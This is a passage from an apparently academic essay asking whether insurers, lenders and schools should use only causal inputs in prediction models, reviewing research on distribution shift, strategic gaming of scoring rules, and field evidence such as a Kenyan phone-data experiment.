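4. So we should presume that such a system is illegitimate unless its developer shows that it avoids the usual failings.

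To support premise 3, Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They chose eight important ones and checked each against seven objections, such as biased measurements and a lack of ways to appeal. They found at least partial evidence that every objection applied to every example. But the evidence was uneven, and for Velogica, a life-insurance tool, it was partial or circumstantial on all seven objections. They attribute this to secrecy and a lack of research.

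Wang and colleagues called the systems "presumptively illegitimate" in the abstract of their 2023 draft. For the 2024 journal version, they changed this to say that the concerns cause such systems to fail on their own terms. This claim is about whether the systems work, and it is easier to defend than a claim about whether anyone may use them.

One of the seven objections is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a college's model gives two students the same chance of dropping out, one because they are struggling and the other because they plan to move to another city. Extra teaching might keep the first student but probably not the second. A decision can also change the outcome the model predicted. If a lender charges a risky borrower more interest, the borrower becomes more likely to default.

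Kleinberg and colleagues argue that prediction is enough for a large class of decisions. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they came across no policy problem like this. Insurance pricing may be closer to the umbrella case than that suggests. An insurer mainly wants its premiums to cover its claims, so it needs to know what each group will cost, and it isn't choosing a treatment for anyone. Still, the premium can affect who buys insurance and how much they drive.

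A more practical objection is that the alternatives may be worse. Officials often write crude eligibility rules and never test them, and human judgement is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if nothing better is available. They suggest alternatives such as simpler models, fixed categories and lotteries among qualified applicants.

A minimum driving age is a crude generalisation about teenagers, but it seems fairer than West Dakota's score because everyone knows the rule in advance and eventually reaches the age. These advantages don't depend on whether being young causes accidents.

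The argument calls for causal knowledge of an intervention's effects, which the causal restriction does not require. The second student's move to another city is a cause of dropping out, so it would pass the any-cause test, but the college would still have to study the effects of extra teaching to learn whom the teaching would help. All four researchers returned to the gap between prediction and intervention with a larger group, in Liu, Raji and colleagues' *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

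### Is causation what matters?

Suppose one driver has an inherited disease that occasionally causes blackouts, and another fills in forms without using capital letters. Our insurer finds that each belongs to a group whose members cost $400 more than average to insure, and charges each of them $400 more. The causal restriction would allow the first charge and forbid the second, even though the first driver can do nothing about the disease and the second could easily use capital letters. The restriction addresses the second driver's complaint that the charge has nothing to do with driving, but not the first driver's complaint about paying for bad luck.

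This comparison varies both causation and control, so it can't show which matters more. The other possible pairs hold one of them fixed.

| | The driver can change it | The driver can't change it |
|---|---|---|
| It causes claims | High mileage | A disease that causes blackouts |
| It only predicts claims | Typing without capitals | A harmless gene that often accompanies a harmful one |

Take the two facts that the driver can't change. Suppose one in ten people with gene A has blackouts because of it. Gene B is harmless, but one in ten people with gene B also has gene C, which always causes blackouts. An insurer that knows only which of genes A and B a driver has would estimate a 10% risk of blackouts either way. Although gene A causes blackouts and gene B is only correlated with them, nine in ten people in each group will never have a blackout and will pay for the crashes of the tenth.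 It is hard to see why the insurer would wrong the nine with gene B but not the nine with gene A.

The people with gene B have one extra complaint if the insurer could easily test them for gene C but doesn't. But the people with gene A would have the same complaint if a test could show which of them will have blackouts. Both groups would be objecting that the insurer had ignored better evidence, and that objection has little to do with causation.

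Causation matters more for the two facts the driver can change. Charging for mileage gives people a reason to drive less, and so crash less, whereas charging for typing without capitals only makes them change a harmless habit.

Control alone is not a good test either. If insurers could charge for any changeable habit that predicted claims, customers would have to watch what they bought, read and typed in case it counted against them. The surveys on fair pricing found strong objections to insurers using grocery purchases and browsing, which people can control. But few people object to insurers using past at-fault crashes, which nobody can undo. A rule about relevant past choices explains these reactions better than a rule about causes or present control.

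A rule that allowed only evidence of people's choices could be much stricter than the causal restriction. Wang and colleagues cite research by Moritz Hardt and Michael Kim, who found that models in many fields were hardly more accurate than models that used only people's circumstances. If most of a model's accuracy comes from circumstances, a choices-only rule would remove most of it. The causal restriction could preserve much of it, because circumstances such as poverty often help cause the outcomes being predicted.

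### What each argument would do for the sick driver

The sick driver costs the insurer $400 a year and pays $1,040. The four arguments would change that premium by different amounts.

| Argument | What the insurer would have to do | Likely premium |
|---|---|---|
| Individualized evidence | Use facts with any causal connection to future claims | $1,040, if carelessness links credit and claims |
| Respect for choices | Also consider available evidence of how the person drives | Closer to $400, if that evidence is good |
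| Right to explanation | Explain the rule and the reasons for it | $1,040, unless the driver challenges it successfully |
| Legitimacy | Show that its pricing is accurate, fair and efficient | $1,040, if the insurer can show this |
| The causal restriction | Stop using credit | $800 |

None of the four arguments justifies the causal restriction as stated. Vredenburgh's comes closest, since people can make better use of rules based on causes, but it supports only a preference for causes that they can change. Eidelson's supports a duty to consider people's choices, and Selbst and Barocas support a duty to document and justify a model. Wang and colleagues would require developers to show that their decisions do some good. Thomson's argument is most useful as a rule for accusations, where it would allow decisions based on effects that the restriction forbids.

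A duty to consider choices would be worth more to the sick driver than the restriction, but only if the driver can offer some evidence of careful driving. A careful new driver with the same credit record and no driving history would gain nothing from that duty but would save $240 under the restriction.

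## How much accuracy is lost, and is anything gained in reliability?

A decision-maker under the causal restriction knows less about each person, so its predictions will usually get worse for the kind of people it already serves. Supporters can reply that accuracy on those people is the wrong test. An insurer, for example, trains a model on past customers but uses it on future ones, perhaps in another state or after a recession. Researchers call it a distribution shift when the population a model is used on differs from the one it was trained on. If correlations change while causal relationships stay the same, a causal model might be less accurate on familiar cases but lose less accuracy on new ones.

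### The worst-case guarantee

A mathematical result supports this hope. Nastl and Hardt (2024) describe the result in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* before testing it on real data.

Let Y be the target and X the recorded inputs, which include every direct cause of Y. The causal model is the formula by which those causes produce Y, apart from random noise, and it ignores all the other inputs. Now imagine every population that someone could create by setting the inputs to new values, however extreme. For any model f, let E_Q[loss(Y, f(X))] be its average error in one of these populations, Q. Then:

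causal model = the f that minimises max_Q E_Q[loss(Y, f(X))]

Every possible model does worst in some population, and the causal model's worst result is better than any other model's.

A model that gives weight to a non-cause can make arbitrarily large errors, because changing that input changes the prediction but not the target. If a fault at a credit bureau gave every driver a bad record, our hypothetical car insurer would raise its premiums although nobody had become a worse driver. If everyone drove more, the insurer would also raise its premiums, but claims would rise too.

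The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

1. The data include every direct cause of the target.
2. The new population differs from the old one only in its inputs, so the same causes still produce the target in the same way.
3. The developer has enough data to learn the causal formula accurately.

Insurers can't observe much of what causes losses, such as how carefully people drive. In social life, the same cause also often has different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

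Even when all three hold, the guarantee covers only the worst case, and a model can have the lowest worst-case error while doing poorly in ordinary conditions. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified skin cancer example that has two causes and two symptoms. A developer trains a model on one group of patients and uses it on another, in which both causes and one symptom have shifted by an amount t, while the other symptom is as informative as before. The table gives the average squared error of three models, with t measured in standard deviations of the random variation in each input.

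| Size of shift (t) | Causes only | Causes and the stable symptom | All four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

The error of the model with all four inputs is 1/3 + t²/9, so it grows without limit as the shift t increases, as the theory predicts. But the causes-only model has a higher error until the shift reaches about 2.4 standard deviations, and it never has the lowest error of the three models. Someone who knew which symptom was stable could use it to get the same protection against large shifts with half the error, but the any-cause test would exclude that symptom, which is an effect of the target.

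### Sixteen tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt tested whether the guarantee helps with the kind of data that institutions hold, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people, then evaluated them on other members of the same groups and on a group missing from the training data, such as people of another race or from another region or school.

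They sorted the inputs after consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. An input counted as causal only if it almost certainly affected the target and the target was unlikely to affect it. The broader "arguably causal" set added inputs whose influence was plausible but uncertain, or might run in both directions.

In the diabetes task, only four of the 25 inputs were clearly causal: education, sex, marital status and past smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because diabetes can also affect weight through insulin treatment. Six were effects of diabetes, including high blood pressure, strokes and having health insurance, which the cost of treatment encourages people to get.

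| Task | All inputs | Clearly causal | Clearly or arguably causal | Effects of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 11 | 21 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 8 | 36 | None identified |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 5 | 1,445 | None identified |

The models included XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), neural networks, and several methods designed to withstand distribution shift. In the eight tasks with enough data from different groups, Nastl and Hardt also tried five causal methods, which look for relationships that stay the same across groups. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

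Allowing for statistical error, models trained on all the inputs were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, in both the familiar and the new populations. Models trained on the arguably causal inputs came second, and those trained on only the clearly causal inputs came last. In seven tasks, this last group essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone. None of the five causal methods did better than an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal inputs.

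The causal models were no more reliable on a new population either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly more between the familiar and the new population when the models used only clear causes. Their accuracy fell less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the same outcome for nearly everyone. Such predictions are barely affected by changes in the inputs, but they are no use for deciding who needs care.

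In the five tasks where some inputs were effects of the target, models using only those inputs did no better in the familiar population than a constant guess, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new population. But adding those inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new population in all five tasks, so inputs that predict poorly alone can still be useful when combined with others.

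### How large was the loss?

The loss of accuracy varied a great deal by task. Nastl and Hardt's charts of accuracy in the new population span only about one percentage point for diabetes and unemployment, but about 20 points for income.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, reran eight of the tasks, sorting the inputs in the same way, and published averages. They chose the models' settings at random rather than tuning them, so the figures are probably lower than a careful developer would get.

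| Model | Population | Clear causes only | Clear and arguable causes | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Familiar | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| XGBoost | New | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | Familiar | 80.5% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| Neural network | New | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |

With XGBoost, the best model in the comparison, a rule that allowed only clear causes would lower accuracy in new populations by seven percentage points. A rule that also allowed arguable causes would lower it by 0.3 points. The accuracy lost under the any-cause test therefore depends mostly on whether a developer has to establish each cause beyond serious doubt or only make a plausible case for it. If a plausible case is enough, the loss is small, but the test is then much closer to the story test.

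The neural network did slightly better in new populations when the inputs that weren't even arguably causal were removed, and so did two of the methods designed for distribution shift. This qualifies Nastl and Hardt's finding that using every input always works best. They compared the best models they could find for each set of inputs, so a developer with a weaker model may benefit from removing some inputs.

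Requiring strict proof of causation has an awkward result in the income task. The four clear causes were age, sex, race and place of birth, while education, occupation and hours worked were only arguably causal. A lender that could estimate income only from clear causes would have to rely on facts that discrimination law treats with the most suspicion and ignore the applicant's job.

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they probably misclassified some inputs. To see whether this mattered, they removed causal inputs one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of inputs in each of 14 tasks. The main finding held up, with one exception. In a task predicting whether pupils would answer a maths question correctly, some models did better in new schools without the input recording which skill the question tested. The skill tested is one of the clearest causes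 in the study, but it was the only input whose removal reliably helped. The mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones.

### Why the guarantee didn't help

These results don't refute the theorem. Nastl and Hardt argue that its assumptions were unlikely to hold in their data, and we can infer little about 16 ordinary cases from a guarantee about the worst case. In simulations where they controlled the size of the shift, using all the inputs was best unless the shift was large and affected only the effects of the target, in which case using only the causal inputs was best.

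Our insurer example shows how a correlate can help when a cause is missing from the data. In its home state, where half of drivers are careless, the insurer charges low-mileage drivers $800 if it uses mileage alone. If it also uses credit, it charges $560 to those with good credit and $1,040 to those with bad credit. Suppose it uses these same prices in two other states.

In the first state, 70% of drivers are careless, and credit records reflect carelessness just as they did at home. Low-mileage drivers there cost an average of $960. If the insurer uses only mileage, it still charges them $800, because its data doesn't show the difference. If it also uses credit, it finds bad records among 62% of these drivers instead of 50%, so its average premium rises to $858. That is still too low, but it accounts for part of the increase in carelessness, which the insurer can't observe.

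In the second state, half of drivers are careless, as at home, but a recession has turned half of the good credit records bad. Nobody drives differently, so the average cost is still $800. The insurer that uses mileage alone charges the right amount. The one that uses credit finds bad records among 75% of drivers and charges an average of $920.

| State | Average cost per low-mileage driver | Average premium using mileage alone | Average premium using mileage and credit |
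|---|---|---|---|
| Home | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| More careless drivers | $960 | $800 | $858 |
| Recession | $800 | $800 | $920 |

The theorem covers changes like the recession, in which an input changed and the target did not. In the state with more careless drivers, an unrecorded cause changed, which breaks the first assumption and leaves the mileage-only model with no guarantee. Whether dropping correlates makes a model more reliable depends on how common and how large each kind of change is. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, changes like the recession were apparently too rare or too small to outweigh the information lost by dropping the correlates.

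They suggest another reason why using all the available features might work. A new population may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. A rule that makes the best possible prediction for each kind of person will still do so when the proportions change, so a developer facing such a population needs an accurate model more than a causal one.

### Later work on both sides

Reddy and colleagues support the explanation that involves unrecorded causes. They focus on hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influence both the inputs and the target. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. When those policies differ between states, the relationship between income and food stamps also differs, so even a genuine cause no longer predicts the target in the same way. In simulated data with a known hidden confounder,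 adding inputs that reflected it reduced the error in new populations.

Their evidence that this happens in the real tasks is less direct. They found that the relationship between the inputs and the target changed from one population to another in all eight datasets. Hidden confounding would produce this pattern, but so could a change in the causal process itself. They also asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders, which gives plausible candidates rather than measurements.

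Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, explain why methods that search for constant relationships often fail to beat ordinary training. The theory behind these methods usually assumes that the developer has many varied training populations or knows something about the new one. With only a few populations, the developer can't check whether a relationship that looks constant will hold elsewhere. Requiring constancy may also discard information that the model needs. This fits the poor results of the five causal methods in Nastl and Hardt's tests.

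The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *CAFE* (2026), which describes a system that automatically builds new inputs from existing ones, much as a lender might divide an applicant's debts by their income. The system uses an approximate causal graph as a guide. Under artificial shifts, its performance fell only a quarter to a third as much as that of the best correlation-guided systems. On US census data, it kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its performance when the data changed from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of the three changes, one of the correlation-guided systems did worse than a model that used the raw inputs.

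That result qualifies Nastl and Hardt's pessimism, because it suggests that causal knowledge can make a model more reliable even on census data like theirs. It gives weaker support to the causal restriction, because the system uses the causal graph as a guide and does not ban whatever the graph leaves out. The artificial shifts were also designed to leave the causal process intact, an assumption that real populations often violate.

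*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports gains on five real datasets from a method that reduces a trained model's reliance on non-causal features. The researchers vary the features they believe to be irrelevant, find which parts of the model's internal representation change most, and subtract those parts before the model makes its prediction. They must know in advance which changes leave the causes alone. This is easy for a photograph of an animal, where a new background doesn't change the species, but much harder for a loan applicant, because it is often disputed whether an email address or a postcode matters.

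*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) also found an advantage in using causes. It tested ways to predict whether a language model would complete a task correctly under unfamiliar conditions. Methods that used the internal features causing the model's answer were significantly more robust than methods that used other features, and one of these causal methods gave the best results on eight of ten tasks. But researchers can establish causes in a language model by altering its internal features and observing what happens to its answer, an experiment insurers can't run on their customers.

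Kostin and colleagues show how a developer can avoid choosing a model in advance. The developer trains several models, some restricted to inputs whose relationship with the target should stay constant and one using every input, then compares them on a small number of cases from the new population. In the simplified setting they study, the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' errors. In the skin-cancer example, after a shift of three standard deviations, the error of the model with all four inputs is 0.83 higher than that of the model with only the stable symptom. After a shift of one, it is 0.06 lower, so a developer would need about 15 times as many cases to tell which model was better. When the difference is too small to detect, choosing the wrong model adds little error.

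An insurer entering a new state could do something similar with its first year of claims. The causal restriction would prevent this because it bans the model with all the inputs before any claims come in, even in states where that model would have been more reliable.

### When the hospital changed its records

Correlates do sometimes become much less predictive. Nastl and Hardt describe a study by Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its clinical information system, and this fundamentally changed how it recorded measurements. Although patients' bodies worked as before, models trained on the raw data made much worse predictions after the change.

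The models had learned to rely on entries in the old system that were correlated with outcomes but did not cause them. When Nestor and colleagues grouped the entries into expert-defined medical concepts, so that different records of the same bodily measurement counted as one input, performance stayed surprisingly steady.

Nastl and Hardt say this may support causal modelling if the medical concepts reflect causal relationships. But the grouping would help just as much with a symptom, which is an effect of the disease. The grouping worked because it separated what the hospital measured from how the hospital recorded it. A lender could take the same precaution by checking that "employed" means the same thing on its old and new application forms, whether or not employment causes repayment.

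Predictions based on causes can also fail. The hospital model rated asthma patients as low-risk because intensive care had protected them. Asthma passes the any-cause test because it led hospitals to give extra treatment, which lowered the patients' risk. The restriction would therefore have kept asthma as an input, and the prediction would still have failed for patients whom doctors sent home without that treatment. To avoid the mistake, doctors needed to know *how* asthma affected the outcome and whether it would still do so in the same way after their decision.

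### What happened to premiums after the EU ban?

The *Test-Achats* ruling ended sex-based insurance premiums in the EU on 21 December 2012, creating a large natural experiment in what happens when insurers lose a predictive factor.

The effect depends on what else insurers use to set premiums. In the earlier example, men cost more only because more of them drove a high mileage. An insurer that priced by sex alone would have to replace premiums of $1,100 for men and $900 for women with $1,000 for everyone, assuming it insured equal numbers of each. If an insurer already priced by mileage, nobody's premium would change and it would lose no accuracy, though it would still collect more from men on average.

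A gap of this kind seems to have persisted in the British car insurance market. Price-comparison sites there kept reporting higher average premiums for men than for women years after the ban. These averages compare different people driving different cars, so they show neither that insurers broke the rule nor how much accuracy insurers lost. Some of the gap may come from factors insurers had always used, and some from giving those factors more weight once they could no longer price by sex.

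The loss of a factor can't by itself explain why insurance had become "more expensive for all" by January 2013, as the German newspaper reported. If the same people buy the same cover and make the same claims, lower accuracy raises some premiums and lowers others. Insurers may have added a safety margin because they didn't know how many men and women would buy at the new prices, or their other costs may have risen. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need quotes for identical customers from before and after December 2012, along with quotes from a country where the ban didn't apply.

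## Are causal inputs harder to game?

Unlike drivers and borrowers, the people in Nastl and Hardt's datasets had no reason to influence the models, because nobody was using those models to make decisions about them. If our hypothetical car insurer charges more for bad credit, some drivers will repair their credit records, which may then reveal less about how they drive. Supporters of the causal restriction can argue that causes don't have this weakness, because a driver who changes a cause of claims also changes the claims.

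### Gaming and improvement

Suppose a rule f gives someone with recorded facts x a decision worth f(x) to them, and changing those facts to x′ would cost them c(x, x′). They will make the change if:

f(x′) − f(x) > c(x, x′)

The change is improvement if it also makes the target better, and gaming if it affects only the decision.

By this definition, repairing a credit record to save $480 is gaming, and cutting mileage to save $400 is improvement. If paying off one overdue bill of $100 repairs the record, a driver with bad credit will do it.

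The difference matters to the insurer once many people respond to its prices. Of its 1,000 low-mileage drivers, 500 have bad credit. Suppose 250 of those repair their records, careful and careless drivers alike. At the old prices, the insurer now collects $680,000 in premiums and pays $800,000 in claims. The 750 drivers who now have good records make 54 claims, so the insurer raises their premium from $560 to $720. The other 250 still pay $1,040. If everyone repaired their records, credit would no longer help predict claims, and all 1,000 drivers would pay $800, as they would if the insurer were banned from using credit. But when drivers cut their mileage, premiums and claims fall together, and mileage predicts claims as well as before.

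### A school that counts books

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the standard model of gaming. In its example, a school selects children by the number of books at home, which is highly correlated with success at school. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with unread books.

In the model, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and may change their facts at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so they make a change that leads to acceptance only if it costs less than 2. Jury tries to classify people correctly according to their *original* facts.

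Jury's best response is often to raise the threshold. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 40 more to get a child in. If the school sets the threshold at 100, every family with at least 60 books gets in. If it sets the threshold at 140, families that started with 100 or more buy what they need and the others give up. The school then makes every decision correctly, but families that started with 100 to 139 books have to buy books they didn't want.

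Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs work as they do for books, where the cost of a change depends only on a value for the old facts and a value for the new ones. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a local optimum, roughly a rule that no small change would improve, can't be found efficiently unless a conjecture similar to P ≠ NP is false.

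They also tested their method on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers can easily change the number of words in a post but lose money if they remove a web link or phone number, since the post exists to advertise it. Their method beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming, though they simulated the gaming rather than observing real spammers. The method resisted gaming because it accounted for how difficult or expensive each feature was to change, without requiring knowledge of which features were causes.

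The model assumes that nothing people do can change the target, so it counts every response as gaming. It leaves out the child who reads the new books and does better at school. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops this assumption and offers a learning method that allows for changes in both the inputs and the target.

### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Some rules do more than resist gaming, because they give people a reason to improve. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a rule f produces as:

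I(f) = average target after people respond to f − average target before

The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero. Otherwise they say it encourages gaming.

Their example is a company that selects software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing teaches people to program, applicants who contribute more to get hired also become better engineers. But if contributions only reflect skill that people already have, the extra contributions don't improve anyone's skill. The company's data on past applicants could look the same in both cases.

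Miller and colleagues proved that anyone who can reliably design rules for improvement must be able to tell causes from effects. A tool for designing such rules would take data about people and how hard each possible change would be for them, then either find a rule that produces improvement or report that none exists. If skill is the target and applicants can change only their contributions, the tool finds a rule when contributions cause skill, but reports failure when skill causes contributions, because no rule can work. By running the tool on each linked pair of variables, we could find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. We generally can't find those directions from observational data alone, so the tool must get causal knowledge from somewhere else. The proof assumes that some change to a cause always improves its effect on average.

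A plausible story is a poor substitute for that knowledge. For example, Miller and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers don't raise productivity by rewarding punctuality, even though the idea sounds sensible.

The proof shows that the *designer* needs causal knowledge, not that every input must be a cause. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample in which X causes the target Y, Y causes Z, and the rule rewards people only for Z. Changing X by a and Z by b costs:

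½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²)

If the costs are scaled so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1, people's best response is to change X by −C₁₂. Suppose C₁₂ is −0.5, meaning that changing X and Z together takes less effort than their separate costs suggest. Everyone then raises X by 0.5, and the target also rises by 0.5. The rule therefore produces improvement even though it uses only an effect of the target.

Charging for past claims can work similarly, because drivers can keep a clean record by driving carefully. But the incentive is weak in our example. Low-mileage drivers cost $1,000 on average if they had a claim last year and $783 if they didn't, so a claim would add $217 to the next premium. A careless driver who becomes careful lowers their chance of a claim by eight percentage points, which saves about $17 a year in expected surcharges.

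Drivers can also avoid the $217 by paying for a $150 dent themselves. This doesn't make them safer, but the insurer has one less claim to pay, so it counts as gaming if the target is crashes but not if the target is claims. As Miller and colleagues point out, people usually judge what counts as gaming from the point of view of whoever runs the system.

### Scores that make gaming a waste of time

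Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can direct people's effort towards improvement. In their classroom example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. An hour of studying raises both by 2 points. An hour of cheating raises the test score by 3, and an hour of copying answers raises the homework score by 3.

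Cheating and copying each raise one score faster than studying does, but studying can still be the better choice because it raises both. Matching one hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying. If the two scores count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If only the test counts, an hour of study still adds 2 points, but an hour of cheating adds 3. Assuming that extra hours are as productive as the first, studying is best as long as the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds of the grade.

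If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, matching the scores from an hour of study would take only 48 minutes. No grading scheme that rewards higher scores could then get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when no such shortcut exists, some weighted sum of the scores makes the desired effort the student's best choice. A fast algorithm can find the weights if the teacher knows how each activity affects each score.

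The causal restriction can make gaming easier because it removes inputs. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a review site that ranks restaurants by their ratings and number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both numbers. Both are mostly effects of good food, yet a site that uses both is harder to game than a site that uses only one.

The restriction does better where scoring people on a correlate would encourage them to make a harmful change. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's concern about risk scores in child welfare. If using food stamps or public housing raises a family's risk score, parents may avoid help they need. The any-cause test would remove these inputs from the score unless using the services endangers children.

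### What has research added since 2025?

*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who both game and improve. It extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully know the rule or the causal graph. This is more realistic, since a driver may not know whether a safety course will make them safer or only earn them a discount.

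*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can choose between gaming and improving. In this model, a firm that anticipates their choices sets a stricter threshold than one that doesn't, which encourages people to improve. If the firm ignores how people respond, requiring equal acceptance rates across groups can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) gives the most direct support for the causal restriction. Suppose an unrecorded factor makes some cases hard to predict, but only within a limited range of the inputs. For instance, borrowers with few savings might be hard to predict, while those who save a little more nearly always repay. If people are willing to change enough, a causal model can induce them to leave that range, making its predictions more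 accurate. If a model relies on non-causal correlations, people may game it instead.

Our insurer doesn't meet that condition, because unrecorded carelessness makes claims uncertain at every mileage. Without the condition, the paper still proves a limit on the causal model's error when populations change, but this is weaker than proving that the model reaches the best possible accuracy.

### The Kenya experiment

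These results depend on assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their inputs. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that recorded over 1,000 facts about how each person used their phone, similar to the data that digital lenders in Kenya use to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid rewards instead.

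In some weeks, participants got the same payment whatever they did. In others, the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers compared these weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Their estimates imply that one US cent per action would lead a typical participant to send about 29 extra texts a week but make only about two extra calls.

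In the last part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. For some participants the app used a standard rule, trained on how people normally used their phones, and for others it used a robust rule, which gave less weight to behaviours that people could easily change. The researchers also randomly chose which participants saw the exact formula, with sliders for working out what different behaviour would earn.

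The results in the table cover all eight characteristics and come from the online appendix to the study (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). The error is the square root of the average squared error in the payment.

| Rule | Error with the formula secret | Error with the formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule, so the robust method avoided 59% of the increase in error from disclosure.

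The robust rule's advantage is less certain in smaller samples. For income alone, the robust rule had an error of $3.48 when disclosed and the standard rule $3.68, but each figure has a standard error of about $0.22. Among participants whom the app had never paid for the behaviours in the formula, the robust rule again did better when disclosed. But the standard rule's error in that group was higher when the rule was secret ($5.12) than when it was disclosed ($4.68). That estimate is also imprecise, but it gives no sign that disclosure increased the standard rule's error for people without practice.

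Björkegren and colleagues criticise the common alternative of using only inputs that seem stable, because it treats every behaviour as either impossible or effortless to change. Their own estimates for predicting income are more favourable to this approach. They expected disclosure to raise the standard rule's error from $3.57 to $3.88. They expected a rule that used only the harder-to-change half of the behaviours to have an error of $3.60 whether or not it was disclosed, compared with $3.59 for the disclosed robust rule. Dropping the easily changed behaviours would therefore have avoided about nine-tenths of the increase in error. For predicting intelligence, where they expected gaming to do little harm, dropping them would have gained nothing.

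This restriction selects inputs by how hard they are to change, not by whether they are causes. The rules limited to harder-to-change behaviours used facts such as the number of phone calls that lasted at least a minute, though making longer calls presumably doesn't raise anyone's income.

Institutions can also retrain a model whenever people learn to game it. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show severe gaming, retraining worked badly when each new model used only the latest data. The squared error was 4,198 at first, 1,491 after one round of retraining and 4,215 after the next, because people kept switching to whatever the new rule rewarded. Retraining on data from all previous rounds reduced the error to 7.2, close to the robust rule's 6.9, but only after several rounds.

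### Do monitored drivers drive more safely?

Our insurer turned to credit because it couldn't observe how carefully people drive, but a device in the car can record some of this. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a programme at a large US insurer in which drivers accepted short-term tracking in return for a possible discount. The data covered more than one million customers from 2012 to 2016, according to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*.

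Jin and Vasserman separated two reasons why monitored drivers might make fewer claims. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became 30% safer while their insurer was monitoring them. If our insurer's low-mileage drivers responded as strongly, their claim rate would fall from 8% to 5.6%, and each would cost the insurer $240 less a year.

The result applies to volunteers during the monitoring period, so we can't infer from it how reluctant drivers would respond or whether the habits last. The insurer also had to offer large discounts to get people to join.

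Driver monitoring can work even if some of the recorded facts don't cause crashes. Hard braking is largely a sign that someone has been following too closely or not paying attention. Most drivers who want to brake less sharply will leave more space, which makes them safer. But a driver could also game the device by going through a light that is turning red instead of braking hard.

### When the causal input is easier to fake

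A causal input protects an insurer only if the insurer can measure it. If drivers declare their own mileage, a high-mileage driver can save $400 by lying, without becoming any less likely to crash. Suppose our insurer prices by mileage alone and half of its 1,000 high-mileage drivers declare a low mileage. The group declaring low mileage now contains 1,500 people who make 140 claims, so everyone in it, including the honest low-mileage drivers, has to pay $933 instead of $800.

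Credit records may be harder to falsify than declared mileage, because lenders report the payments. If the insurer stopped using credit records and relied on declared mileage, it would be replacing a correlate that lenders record with a cause that customers report themselves. Actuaries' professional standard favours characteristics that insurers can verify and customers can't easily manipulate, whether or not those characteristics are causes.

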